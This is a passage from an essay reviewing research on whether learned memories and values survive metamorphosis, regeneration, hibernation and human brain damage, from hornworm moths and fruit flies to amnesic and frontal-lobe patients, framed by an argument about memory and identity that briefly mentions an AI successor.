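Another 22 caterpillars received the shock before the odour, and they did not learn to avoid the odour. This suggests that the trained caterpillars had learned that the odour predicts a shock, rather than becoming wary of smells in general.

If the 27 late-trained moths had chosen at random, a result this lopsided would have come up about once in 200 tries. But the group was small, so the true proportion of such moths that avoid the odour could plausibly be from about 58% to 91%. The result therefore shows that much of the memory survived, but the close match between 78% and 77% doesn't prove that all of it did.

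Blackiston and colleagues also checked whether individual animals made the same choice as caterpillars and as moths. Of 15 trained animals, 80% did, and the researchers conclude that individual preferences lasted through metamorphosis. This adds little to the main result, because about 77% of all the trained moths chose ordinary air. Roughly that share of any subgroup would have chosen it even if an animal's choice as a caterpillar were unrelated to its choice as a moth.

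### Ruling out leftover chemicals

A simpler explanation is that some ethyl acetate stuck to the animals and affected the moths as they emerged. Entomologists call this chemical legacy, and it has misled people before. Fruit flies raised on menthol-scented food are attracted to menthol as adults, but washing their pupal cases removes the attraction, and putting menthol on the cases of other flies creates it.

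Blackiston and colleagues put gel containing ethyl acetate on the pupal cases of untrained animals, and the moths that emerged did not avoid the odour. They also scrubbed the cases of trained animals with a soft brush and distilled water, and they report that these moths still avoided it. The article describes this second control unclearly. The text gives 31 animals but a caption gives 39 moths, and the text doesn't explain what comparison produced the reported p-value of 0.438.

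The main experiment provides better evidence against leftover chemicals as the explanation. The odour-only caterpillars breathed ethyl acetate for as long in each session as the trained ones, so they should have carried about as much of it into the pupa, but they showed no aversion to it as moths.

However, smells around a pupa can affect how the adult behaves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pupal and Adult Experience Affect Adult Response to Food Odour Components*, exposed butterfly pupae to a floral scent for six hours a day over five days and then washed them. The newly emerged butterflies visited flowers with that scent more often than unexposed butterflies did. Such exposure can't explain the moths' behaviour, because it made the butterflies like the scent, whereas the moths disliked theirs. The result is still a reason to be careful with other reports that adult insects prefer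 smells they grew up with.

### Early and late lessons

The caterpillars that learned in the third stage still avoided the odour 10 to 14 days later, after shedding their skins twice, but as moths they did not avoid it significantly. Blackiston and colleagues suggest an explanation based on fruit flies, in which some brain cells form early and lose their branches during metamorphosis, while others form later and keep them. If moths are similar, an early lesson might depend on cells that lose their connections, and a late lesson on cells that keep them. They say only that their results are consistent with this, since nobody had tracked the individual cells in a moth.

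The contrast between early and late training is also weaker than it looks, because the early-trained group had only 15 moths. Even if they had avoided the odour as strongly as the late-trained moths, a group that small would have missed statistical significance nearly half the time.

### How a fruit fly learns to avoid an odour

Insects link odours to rewards and punishments in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the brain. Biologists understand these best in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, where learning to avoid an odour works roughly like this:

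1. An odour activates some of the mushroom body's main cells, the Kenyon cells. Different odours activate different sets of them.
2. The long fibres of the Kenyon cells run through a series of compartments. Each compartment has its own input neurons, most of which release dopamine, and its own output neurons.
3. A shock makes particular input neurons release dopamine into their compartments.
4. If the dopamine arrives while an odour's Kenyon cells are active, the connections from those cells to the output neurons change.
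5. The output neurons in the punishment compartments generally promote approach. After training, the odour drives them less, so the fly tends to avoid it.

The memory is therefore a change in particular connections. For it to work in the adult, the odour must still activate the right Kenyon cells, and those cells must still connect to output neurons that steer the fly away.

In *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila*, Truman, Price and colleagues (2023) followed these neurons from larva to adult. The larval mushroom body has ten compartments and the adult one has sixteen. The researchers traced what happens to 28 of the 32 kinds of input and output neuron that define the larval compartments. Some die, some move to a different compartment, and others leave the mushroom body and serve unrelated functions. Two input neurons end up in the visual part of the adult brain.

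In the larva, activating the dopamine neuron DAN-d1 together with an odour is enough to teach a short-lived aversion to that odour, but activating its neighbour DAN-c1 is not. In the adult, the reverse is true. Both neurons survive into adulthood, but the output neuron that DAN-d1 influences in the larva is paired with DAN-c1 in the adult.

Truman and colleagues found no pair of input and output neurons that lasts from larva to adult in the compartments where the fly stores what it has learned. Few connections among the output neurons last either. Seven of these neurons work in both the larval and the adult mushroom body, which allows 42 possible connections between them. The larva has 7 of these and the adult has 13, but only 3 are the same. If each stage had been wired independently, about 2 would match by chance.

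Some pairings do survive in the calyx, the region where the Kenyon cells receive information about odours. Truman and colleagues also say a memory might persist in a more complicated pathway they didn't examine. They warn against applying their result to moths and beetles, whose larvae spend longer in the egg and hatch with more complex nervous systems. More of a moth's larval neurons may therefore already function as they will in the adult, so the anatomy of flies doesn't cast much doubt on the moth experiment.

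### One report of memory in flies and one of none

Before anyone had traced the circuit, Tully, Cambiazo and Kruse reported in *Memory through metamorphosis in normal and mutant Drosophila* (1994) that adult fruit flies remember what they learned as larvae. The researchers shocked last-stage larvae in the presence of an odour, and the flies still avoided that odour as adults eight days later. Odour alone or shock alone had no such effect. Larvae with either of two mutations that impair memory, *dunce* and *amnesiac*, did not learn and showed no aversion as adults.

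Poppinga, Mika and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila* (2026). They trained groups of about 30 larvae with two odours, pairing only one with a shock. To cancel out any inborn liking for one of the odours, they averaged each group's score with that of a second group trained with the odours' roles swapped.

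Larvae given five training sessions with rests between them remembered the training for at least five hours (16 cohorts, p = 0.013). Other larvae had the same training but were tested as adults, after metamorphosis, and showed no sign of the memory (14 cohorts, p = 0.739).

Poppinga and colleagues then tried to stop the rebuilding. During metamorphosis, the larva's Kenyon cells normally lose their branches and grow new ones. A genetic change largely prevented this, so the adults kept Kenyon cell fibres much like a larva's. As larvae, these flies had a normal five-hour memory in tests of 12 cohorts. As adults, they had no memory in tests of 8 cohorts, and neither did two comparison strains, each also tested in 8 cohorts.

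A third experiment used concentrated salt instead of shock as the punishment. The experimenters trained larvae in groups of about 60, then tested half of each group five hours later and the other half as adults. The larvae remembered the training but the adults did not, with or without pruning. How well the larvae in a group performed also did not predict how well the other half performed as adults.

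Poppinga's team gave larvae five training sessions rather than the eight Tully's team gave, but they think this is unlikely to matter because their larvae learned about as well as Tully's. They also waited longer to test the adults, three to four days after emergence in the shock experiments and five to seven in the salt experiments, compared with two to three days in Tully's. Poppinga and colleagues accept that a memory might therefore have lasted into adulthood and faded just before the test.

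The 2026 study didn't follow the 1994 procedure exactly, so it doesn't show that the earlier result was a mistake. But it used two kinds of punishment and several strains of flies, and its result fits what Truman and colleagues found in the circuit. On present evidence, fruit flies probably don't keep this kind of memory, or keep it only weakly or briefly.

Other insects may well differ. Poppinga and colleagues list positive reports in house flies, two species of beetle, a parasitic wasp and a second moth, *Grapholita molesta*. These reports support the general idea that larval learning can last, but they are not repeats of the hornworm experiment. In one of the beetles, the larva already has an important brain region that develops later in flies, which might help its memories survive.

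### Why a lost memory looks the same as one the fly can't use

Poppinga and colleagues point out that their tests can't distinguish a memory that metamorphosis erased from one the adult fly still has but can't retrieve. They measured only which odour the flies approached, and a fly would make the same choices in either case.

A memory could survive without affecting the adult's behaviour. Larvae and adults smell with different organs and share only some odour receptors, so an odour that activates one set of Kenyon cells in the larva might activate a different set in the adult. Or the right Kenyon cells might respond but no longer connect to anything that makes the fly avoid the odour. This could happen even if the Kenyon cells aren't pruned, because nobody knows whether their input and output neurons would still rearrange.

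The tests also changed between the two ages. One of the odours in the shock experiment strongly repels adult flies, so the experimenters diluted it for the adults. The salt experiment used the same odours at both ages, but the larvae chose between them on a salty plate and the adults in a maze with moving air. People sometimes remember a thing only when they are back in the room where they learned it, and a fly could similarly fail to remember what it learned when the setting changes.

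One way to find out would be to train the adults again. If flies trained on an odour as larvae learned the same lesson faster than flies without that training, some trace must have survived. Experimenters could also activate the relevant Kenyon cells directly and see whether the fly turns away. Neither test could prove that a memory was gone, but a hidden trace would be much less likely if the trained flies learned no faster than the others.

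### Flatworms that grow a new head

Experimenters have used relearning to test memory in planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole head, brain included, from a piece of tail. Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, kept worms for ten days in dishes with a rough floor and fed them liver there. Control worms lived and ate in smooth dishes. The experimenters then put each worm in a rough dish with a spot of liver under a bright light. Planarians avoid light, so they timed how long each worm took to settle in the lit area for three minutes. Worms that knew the rough floor should have hesitated less.

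| Worms | Familiar with rough floor: settled within 8 minutes | Unfamiliar: settled within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, 4 days after training | 60.4% of 225 | 48% of 229 |
| Intact, 12–15 days after training | 84.2% of 70 | 67.1% of 70 |
| New head, after one reminder session | 79.5% of 106 | 64.5% of 104 |

Without the reminder, the worms with new heads showed no significant effect, with a median time of 10.2 minutes for those from familiar worms and 10.3 for the others. A difference appeared only after both groups were reminded with one feeding session in a rough dish, four days before the test. If Shomrat and Levin had stopped at the first test, as the fly experimenters did, they would have reported no memory.

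The effect is modest. With the reminder, the median times were 7.2 and 8.3 minutes (p = 0.027), based on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a difference in how many worms settled within eight minutes is somewhat stronger (p = 0.013, also one-sided).

It is also unclear where the memory was. Shomrat and Levin suggest that the rest of the body holds some trace of the training and passes it to the new brain. They can't completely rule out that changes in the nerves outside the brain made the worms feed sooner.

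In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with sugar. The worms naturally preferred a rough surface, but came to prefer a smooth one after encountering sugar water on it for 12 days. The researchers then cut six trained worms in half and let both halves regrow for a week. The worms that regrew from tails still preferred the smooth surface, as did those that regrew from heads.

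Six is very few, and the article contradicts itself about the comparison group, which had the sugar together with a drug that blocks dopamine. It says in one place that most of these worms kept their natural preference for the rough surface after regrowing, and in another that they preferred the smooth one. If the second statement is right, regrowth alone might change which surface a worm likes, and the main result would mean much less.

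The wider field has a poor record of replication. In the 1950s and 1960s, James McConnell and others reported that planarians could learn to associate a light with a shock and that the memory survived decapitation. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, followed one of the most careful old procedures and found no learning in the first place. In the original study, each worm's responses to the light rose on average by about 1.4 from one block of training to the next. In the repeat, 12 trained worms responded slightly less often as training went on. The researchers also tried newer procedures, a second species and computer scoring of movements, and still found no learning.

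This undermines the older claims about shock and light, because a worm that never learned something can't remember it after regrowing its head. It doesn't directly affect the result of Shomrat and Levin, who used no shocks and found learning in hundreds of intact worms. An independent laboratory still needs to repeat their result.

### Hibernation and injected RNA

Hibernating mammals undergo a milder kind of rebuilding. As a ground squirrel's brain cools, its nerve cells lose many of their connections, which grow back when it warms up. In *Hibernation Effects on Memory in European Ground Squirrels* (2001), Millesi and colleagues taught squirrels to navigate a maze and work a feeding machine. In spring, the squirrels that had hibernated did worse at both tasks than those kept warm and awake, but they could still tell familiar squirrels from strangers. Ruczyński and Siemers found no memory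 loss in *Hibernation Does Not Affect Memory Retention in Bats* (2011). Their bats learned which of three maze arms held food and still chose correctly after two months of hibernation. The two studies used different species and tasks, so their results may differ only because some memories survive hibernation better than others.

In a stranger experiment, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) transferred the effect of training from one animal to another. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* describes their work with *Aplysia*, a large sea slug that pulls in its siphon when touched. According to the review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, they gave slugs a series of tail shocks on two consecutive days, after which the slugs withdrew more strongly even from a light touch. They then removed the slugs' nerve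 centres, extracted the RNA and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, those slugs also reacted more strongly to a touch, while slugs that received RNA from untrained animals did not.

The slugs' RNA transferred sensitisation, a general increase in how strongly the animal reacts. Sensitisation doesn't link a particular cue to a particular event, so it is much simpler than the moth's aversion. Bédécarrats and colleagues found that the effect depended on chemical changes to DNA, and that the RNA made sensory neurons more excitable but not motor neurons. The RNA may therefore have carried something more like a general level of responsiveness than a record of the shocks.

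Even so, the slugs are a problem for the claim that whatever keeps a thing's memories continues that thing. If a learned trait counts as a memory, the recipient kept some of the donor's memory, but nobody would say that the donor lives on in it. The sugar-trained flatworms pose a similar problem because two worms with the same learned preference grew from one. And a fruit fly that remembers nothing from its life as a larva is still the same insect. In these animals, keeping a memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for remaining the same individual.

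A defender of the argument could reply that memory matters more to humans than to flies, because humans know they have a past. That may be right, but then the animal experiments no longer support the argument, and it has to rely on what philosophers say about people.

### Levin's view that a new body reinterprets old memories

*Self-Improvising Memory* (Levin, 2024) argues that when an animal's body changes completely, the interesting puzzle is less where its memories are stored than how the new body can use them. Suppose a caterpillar learns that a certain colour means leaves. The butterfly it becomes doesn't eat leaves, sees differently, and has wings and jointed legs instead of a soft crawling body, so the caterpillar's exact instructions for reaching the leaves would be useless to it. Levin thinks the memory must become more general, so that the colour comes to mean food, and then adapt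 to the new body.

He applies this to memory in general. In his view, a memory is like a message from a past self, and the present self has to work out what it means now. Living things preserve what is important in a memory rather than its details, and he thinks the creative rewriting that people usually see as a flaw in memory is one of its main strengths.

The moth experiment fits this theory but doesn't test it. The moths used a different body to act on what the caterpillars had learned, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The caterpillar's brain may have marked ethyl acetate as bad, and the mark may have survived, so that the moth avoided the chemical using its own inborn machinery. An electric shock is bad for both caterpillars and moths, so the lesson didn't need a new meaning. A better test would be to follow Levin's example of the colour and the leaves, by teaching caterpillars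 that a colour signals leaves and seeing whether the butterflies look for nectar where they see that colour.

The 2026 fly result is harder to reconcile with the theory that nervous systems generally keep what matters and adapt it. Knowing that an odour signals danger would be as useful to an adult fly as to a larva, so this looks like a memory worth keeping. Poppinga and colleagues found no trace of it in the adults' behaviour.

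Levin could answer that he never said every memory survives, or that the flies kept the memory but needed a reminder, as his flatworms did. He could also point out that preserving the larva's Kenyon cells didn't preserve the behaviour, which suggests that keeping the old tissue isn't enough if the rest of the brain can't use it. These answers are reasonable, but a theory that fits both the moths, which remembered, and the flies, which didn't, predicts neither result. It would be more useful if it predicted which lessons an animal will keep.

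The theory offers limited reassurance about an AI successor, because if the later being decides what an old memory means, its own needs will shape that meaning. The butterfly uses a lesson about leaves to find nectar because it wants nectar. Similarly, teenagers still remember their childhoods, but Levin notes that puberty changes a person's brain enough to "strongly re-model our preferences and priorities".

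### A learned dislike and drives that nobody taught

The moth kept a learned tendency to avoid an odour rather than a recollection. To avoid an odour is to treat it as bad, so the experiment shows that something evaluative can survive metamorphosis. This counts against the view that only facts can carry over through such a change.

That gives the successionist's hope some support, though not much. The caterpillar avoided ethyl acetate only because it came before a shock, since untrained caterpillars were indifferent to it. If the aversion were a value, the caterpillar would have avoided the odour for its own sake. It disliked the shock for its own sake, so far as that makes sense for a caterpillar, but a moth presumably dislikes shocks whether or not it was trained earlier. So the training passed on a belief-like link between an odour and a danger, and this link mattered to the moth because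 of a dislike it would have had anyway.

The insect's main drives, meanwhile, change a great deal. In *The making of a maggot brain*, Thum and Gerber (2023) describe such an insect as having a first life dedicated to feeding and growing and a second dedicated to reproduction. The adult moth seeks nectar and a mate. It didn't learn these drives as a caterpillar, from the training or otherwise. They come from its inherited programme of development, which would have produced them even in a moth that remembered nothing.

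An insect can evidently keep a lesson it learned as a caterpillar while gaining aims it did not have before. Levin might say that the drive for food persists and only its object changes, from leaves to nectar. That is plausible for food, but mating doesn't correspond to anything the caterpillar did.

The fly's mushroom body suggests how this might happen. Truman and colleagues report that the larva has four dopamine neurons of the type that mainly signals reward. All four die at metamorphosis, and about 150 new ones replace them. The new neurons respond to sweetness, nutritional value and water, and some are involved in learning about reproduction. The cells that signal punishment change less, and several survive in new positions. So flies replace most of the cells that signal reward to the memory circuit. This evidence is anatomical rather than behavioural, and the new cells may signal some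 of the same rewards as the old ones, since larvae and adults both like sugar.

These experiments tested whether an animal still avoided an odour, fed sooner in a familiar dish, preferred a surface or reacted strongly to a touch. None of the experimenters set out to test whether goals persist, and it isn't clear that insects have values in the sense that matters to people, with reasons and perhaps feelings behind them. The results therefore don't show that metamorphosis destroys an insect's values.

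A test of goals would have to measure what an animal is willing to give up for something. For instance, an experimenter could measure the strongest shock each caterpillar will tolerate to reach food, then check whether the caterpillars that tolerated the most become the moths that tolerate the most to reach nectar. Because both stages share the drive to feed, even a clear positive result would not show whether an aim that only the caterpillar had could survive in an animal built to want something else.

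## Brain injury and dementia as tests of whether memory and values come apart

Unlike moths, people can explain their choices, and their relatives can say what they were like before an injury or illness. Some patients lose nearly all memory of their own lives but still care about the future and other people, while others remember their families but stop caring how their relatives feel.

Psychologists look for a double dissociation when they test whether two abilities can be damaged separately. Suppose a man fails a memory test but passes a test of moral judgement. The memory test may simply be harder, so that almost any brain damage would show up there first. A second patient with the opposite results makes that explanation unlikely.

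Even a clear double dissociation shows only that damage can separate two capacities, which may still depend on each other in a healthy brain. A single patient can show that such a separation is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers have seldom tested the patient before the damage, so it is also hard to tell what changed.

### Two men who lost their past

In 1953, surgeons removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison (H.M.) to treat his epilepsy. They took much of the hippocampus, which people need to form and relive episodic memories. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that H.M. couldn't learn to recognise staff who attended to him several times a day, or find his way to the bathroom. Later tests showed that his childhood memories, which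 researchers first thought had survived, were badly impoverished too.

H.M. is not a good test case for values. The operation also removed most or all of the amygdala, which helps give things their emotional importance, and his emotions were blunted afterwards.

Kent Cochrane, or K.C., is a more useful case. A motorcycle crash in 1981, when he was 30, left him unable to recall any event from his life, although he still knew facts about it, such as that his brother had died. He could also play chess and the piano. He died in 2014, and *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reports that his right hippocampus was 91% smaller than the average for healthy people of his age, and his left 83% smaller.

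K.C. couldn't imagine his own future either. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked how his mind felt when he tried to think about tomorrow, he answered, "Blank, I guess." Yet Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that he didn't live for the moment. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure. His highest scores were for feeling positive about his past and for looking to the future. In another test, he was about as willing as 18 healthy people to forgo a smaller sum paid soon for $100 or $2,000 paid after a delay of up to ten years.

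So K.C. gave weight to the future even though he couldn't picture it. He also understood regret, and said a person who felt it might "try to make it right", though he couldn't name anything he regretted himself.

K.C.'s character did change. Before the crash he was a daredevil who drank and worked as a roadie for rock bands. Afterwards he was calm and content, and *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as polite and friendly but reserved. He had presumably cared about thrills, and he stopped seeking them. The amnesia may not have caused this, since the crash damaged many parts of his brain, and Craver and colleagues note that no study has found a temperament typical of amnesia. K.C. kept many ordinary human concerns, but it would be too strong to say he kept all the values he had at 29.

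K.C. also kept most of his factual knowledge, and many values depend on such knowledge. Nobody can care about opera, for example, without knowing what opera is. His case shows that a person can have values without episodic memory, but it doesn't show that values could survive the loss of every kind of memory.

### What amnesic patients know about their own characters

Some amnesic patients can describe what they are like without remembering anything they have done. *Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who, after a cardiac arrest, couldn't recall a single event from his life. Researchers twice asked him how well each word on a list of personality traits described him. His answers were consistent both times, and they agreed with the ratings given by his daughter, who lived with him. K.C., another amnesic patient, could do this too, and he described the quiet man he had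 become rather than the daredevil he had been.

*Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* reports that K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, failed to update her picture of herself as dementia changed her personality. It explains this by proposing that people store summaries of their traits as factual knowledge, and that K.R. could not revise her summary, though K.C. could still revise his. If that is right, K.R. still had a record of her earlier character after her character had changed.

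The explanation is disputed. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* argues that patients can work out what they are like by introspection. On that view, D.B.'s ratings would reflect his present dispositions, whereas a stored summary might be out of date. His daughter's agreement suggests that his ratings were accurate, however he produced them. But the researchers compared them with her view of him at the time, so the result shows that he knew his character and leaves open whether the amnesia had changed it.

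Amnesia does affect some of the ways the self influences thinking. People usually remember new information better if they relate it to themselves, but *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (2023) reports that patients who have lost memories of their past lose this advantage.

### Moral dilemmas put to amnesic patients

Some theorists have thought that moral judgement depends on episodic memory, because people judge an action partly by imagining themselves doing it. Craver, Keven and colleagues tested this in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (2016) by giving K.C. and other amnesic patients moral dilemmas designed for healthy adults. According to Gao and colleagues, K.C. strongly favoured the utilitarian answers, which accept harm to a few people to help more, and each time explained that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. The other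 patients had no such extreme bias, and one leaned the opposite way.

*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports a clearer pattern in five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after brain inflammation. They and 11 healthy men of similar age and ability read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the action described. In a typical high-conflict scenario, a submarine is short of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway. In a low-conflict scenario, a driver can leave a bleeding hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats.

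| Kind of scenario | Number of scenarios | "Yes" answers from patients | "Yes" answers from healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral question | 18 | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Moral but impersonal | 11 | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The patients' judgments differed from the healthy men's only in the high-conflict scenarios, where the patients approved of harming one person to save others about half as often. Finger sensors showed stronger emotional arousal in the patients, whatever the scenario. Afterwards, most of the patients said they had gone by gut feeling. The healthy men had usually pictured the scene and worked out rules, for instance that it was more acceptable to sacrifice a soldier who was already fatally wounded.

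These patients still cared about other people. They minded killing more than the healthy men did, and none of them would have left the hiker. But they gave less weight to the people the killing would save, and McCormick and colleagues suggest this was because the patients couldn't picture the consequences. So memory damage can change a person's decisions even when their concerns remain.

The damage was much milder than K.C.'s. On average, the men's left hippocampus was about 17% smaller than in healthy men and the right about 12% smaller, and the men still recalled some details of past events. Their relatives also reported changes in character. The tendency to be easily overwhelmed had risen by an average of 2.4 points and dependency by 2.0, where the largest possible increase was six.

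*Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane, 2021) found the same reluctance to accept harm in other amnesic patients, who also rated the harmful actions as more emotionally intense than healthy people did. The one exception was a patient whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides.

K.C.'s utilitarian answers don't fit this pattern, possibly because of a second injury. His autopsy showed that he also had damage in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. Gao and colleagues suggest that this area produces the aversion to harming someone and that the hippocampus regulates it. On their account, damage to the hippocampus alone makes the aversion too strong, while damage to both areas leaves only utilitarian calculation. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of one man's answers. K.C. might also have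 given utilitarian answers before the crash.

### E.V.R. and damage to the frontal lobes

The orbitofrontal cortex overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, E.V.R., who had lost much of this area on both sides when surgeons removed a large tumour. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy* (2026), E.V.R. was happily married, had two well-adjusted children and was a leader in his community before the operation. Afterwards his personality changed profoundly and he lost respect for social conventions.

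E.V.R. still knew how people are supposed to behave, even when he failed to behave that way in his own life. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested him on social problems and moral reasoning, he did at least as well as healthy people.

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes a similar pattern as typical of other patients with such damage in adulthood. They usually score normally on tests of memory, language and intelligence, but they become self-centred, lack empathy and make poor decisions. Their emotions are flat apart from outbursts, often when they are frustrated.

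Their answers to moral dilemmas are harder to interpret. Six vmPFC patients in an earlier study led by Michael Koenigs approved 70.5% of the harmful actions in high-conflict scenarios, more than the comparison groups did. But the healthy men whom McCormick and colleagues tested on almost the same scenarios approved nearly as many, 65%. Many philosophers would also approve of shooting the injured sailor, so approving doesn't show that someone has stopped caring about people.

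The patients' apparent lack of emotion is more telling. Healthy people show a skin response to such dilemmas, and those with stronger responses tend to approve of harm less often. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that vmPFC patients show no such response before they approve of harming someone.

When the damage comes early, patients may never acquire the usual values. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two young adults, aged 20 and 23, whose vmPFC was injured before they were ten. Both lacked empathy and behaved amorally. These are only two cases, and a serious injury can disrupt a childhood in other ways. Still, the cases suggest that teaching a child what other people value may not be enough to make the child value it too.

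### How much Phineas Gage changed

The case of Phineas Gage, the most famous frontal lobe patient, is much less reliable evidence than E.V.R.'s. Gage was a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont when an explosion drove an iron bar through his head on 13 September 1848. Within about two weeks he recognised his mother and uncle, and he remembered visitors and events since the accident. According to the usual story, he kept his memory and intelligence but changed from a responsible, popular man into one who cared nothing for his commitments or other people's feelings.

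Most of what we know about Gage's later life comes from his doctor, John Harlow. *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* (2022) notes that Harlow wrote his detailed account about 20 years after the accident and eight years after Gage's death, and that the account is vague about Gage's personality. Henry Bigelow, a professor of surgery at Harvard, had described Gage as fully recovered. Both men may have seen what they expected, because doctors were then debating whether particular parts of the brain have particular functions.

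Bigelow's verdict is not good evidence about character either. In *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar* (1850), he says he observed Gage in Boston for several weeks and satisfied himself that the injury had happened and that he knew its extent. He had good reason to focus on the injury, since *A Wonderful Skull* (1868) recalls that many eminent surgeons thought the story physiologically impossible.

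Gage's later life suggests he adapted fairly well. *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage* notes that he travelled around New England, held several jobs and spent some years in South America. A surviving portrait shows a well-dressed, confident-looking man. He probably behaved differently for a time, but nobody knows how deep the change was or how long it lasted.

The case of E.L., a modern patient with a very similar injury, shows that generalising from Gage is risky. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* reports eight years of tests that found no change in emotions or social behaviour. The damage was limited to one side of the brain, and the rest seems to have compensated. Few people would have heard of Gage if he had turned out like E.L., so famous cases may exaggerate the usual effects of such injuries.

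### Frontotemporal dementia

Dementia gives researchers larger groups of patients to study. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually changes a person's conduct and character, usually starting in middle age. *Fourteen years later* (2025), a review of how doctors diagnose it, lists six core features:

- disinhibition
- apathy
- loss of sympathy or empathy
- compulsive behaviour
- overeating or putting things in the mouth
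- trouble with planning and control, while episodic memory and spatial ability are preserved

A doctor can diagnose "possible" frontotemporal dementia when a patient has at least three of its characteristic symptoms. A patient may steal, make crude jokes without embarrassment, or respond inappropriately when a relative is diagnosed with a serious illness. About half of patients behave in sociopathic ways, according to *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013).

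Because of the sixth feature, good episodic memory counts towards the diagnosis, so a person who lost both memory and empathy would be less likely to receive it. Diagnosed patients therefore have fairly good memories partly because of how doctors select them. They are still real cases of people losing empathy while keeping fairly good memories, but they can't show how often the two losses occur separately.

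Comparing frontotemporal dementia directly with Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory early, is more informative. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms and could make impersonal moral judgements, but only the patients with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with quick moral judgements that depend on emotion. Having a brain disease can't by itself explain this difficulty, since the Alzheimer's patients had one too.

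The review also covers a study of eight people with Alzheimer's whose social understanding was fairly normal, with only mild difficulty working out what others were thinking. Together with the frontotemporal cases, this is about the closest the evidence comes to a double dissociation between patient groups.

### Where memory and valuation meet in the brain

Values depend on several parts of the brain. The amygdala marks things as threatening or important, and the striatum learns from outcomes that are better or worse than expected. The orbitofrontal cortex and ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) use such signals to compare options. Greene and Young (2020) describe research that distinguishes several kinds of value in the brain, and note that social cues, explicit rules and imagined events can all affect them.

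A standard model of how people learn from outcomes helps explain why a preference can outlast the memories behind it. After each experience, the learner adjusts an estimate *V* of how good something is:

new *V* = old *V* + α × (outcome − old *V*)

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose a woman expects a restaurant to be worth 5 out of 10, then has a meal worth 9. If α is 0.2, her estimate rises to 5.8, and a second meal worth 9 raises it to 6.44. The estimate doesn't record who was with her or what she ate. She could forget both meals and still prefer the restaurant, much as the moths avoided an odour without having to recall the shocks.

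But people often need to remember particular outcomes as well. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but lose money overall, and the other two pay less but make a profit. Healthy people gradually learn to prefer the profitable decks. Amnesic patients and patients with orbitofrontal damage both do badly. According to Gao and colleagues, the orbitofrontal patients keep choosing the losing decks, whereas the amnesic patients choose at random, perhaps because they don't remember the results of earlier choices.

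K.C. also failed the four-deck task, but he did well on a card game that doesn't depend on memory. In that game, players who stop the dealer sooner win more if they hold the winning card, but they are less likely to hold it. K.C. preferred to wait for at least three of the five cards, so he was neither reckless nor impulsive. His trouble with the four decks probably came more from poor memory than from not caring about gains and losses.

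Three main bundles of nerve fibres also link the hippocampus and the vmPFC, and an injury to either area can cut them. McCormick and colleagues' 2018 review shows that memory is not fully intact after vmPFC damage either. In one study, vmPFC patients described single moments from their past in as much detail as healthy people, which patients with temporal lobe damage couldn't do. In another, vmPFC patients gave far less detail than healthy people about whole events. So patients like E.V.R. keep much more of their past than K.C. did, but probably not all of it.

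### Whether the patients still hold their values

Patients with frontal damage may have kept their values but lost the ability to act on them, like an alcoholic who loves his children but spends the rent money on drink. If so, they don't show that memory can survive without values, and only the amnesic half of the double dissociation would remain. K.C. and the other amnesic patients would still show that people can care about things without episodic memory, but that wouldn't refute the argument from memory, which depends on the claim that memory never survives without values.

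Some evidence supports this rival reading. *Case report*, on criminal responsibility in frontotemporal dementia, says that patients may understand what they are doing and sometimes admit that it was wrong. It attributes their conduct to damage in circuits that normally restrain behaviour. That seems to explain well why a man would grab food from a stranger's plate. But patients only need to know a rule to admit that they broke it, and these patients still know the rules. Someone who also held the value behind the rule would be troubled by having broken the rule.

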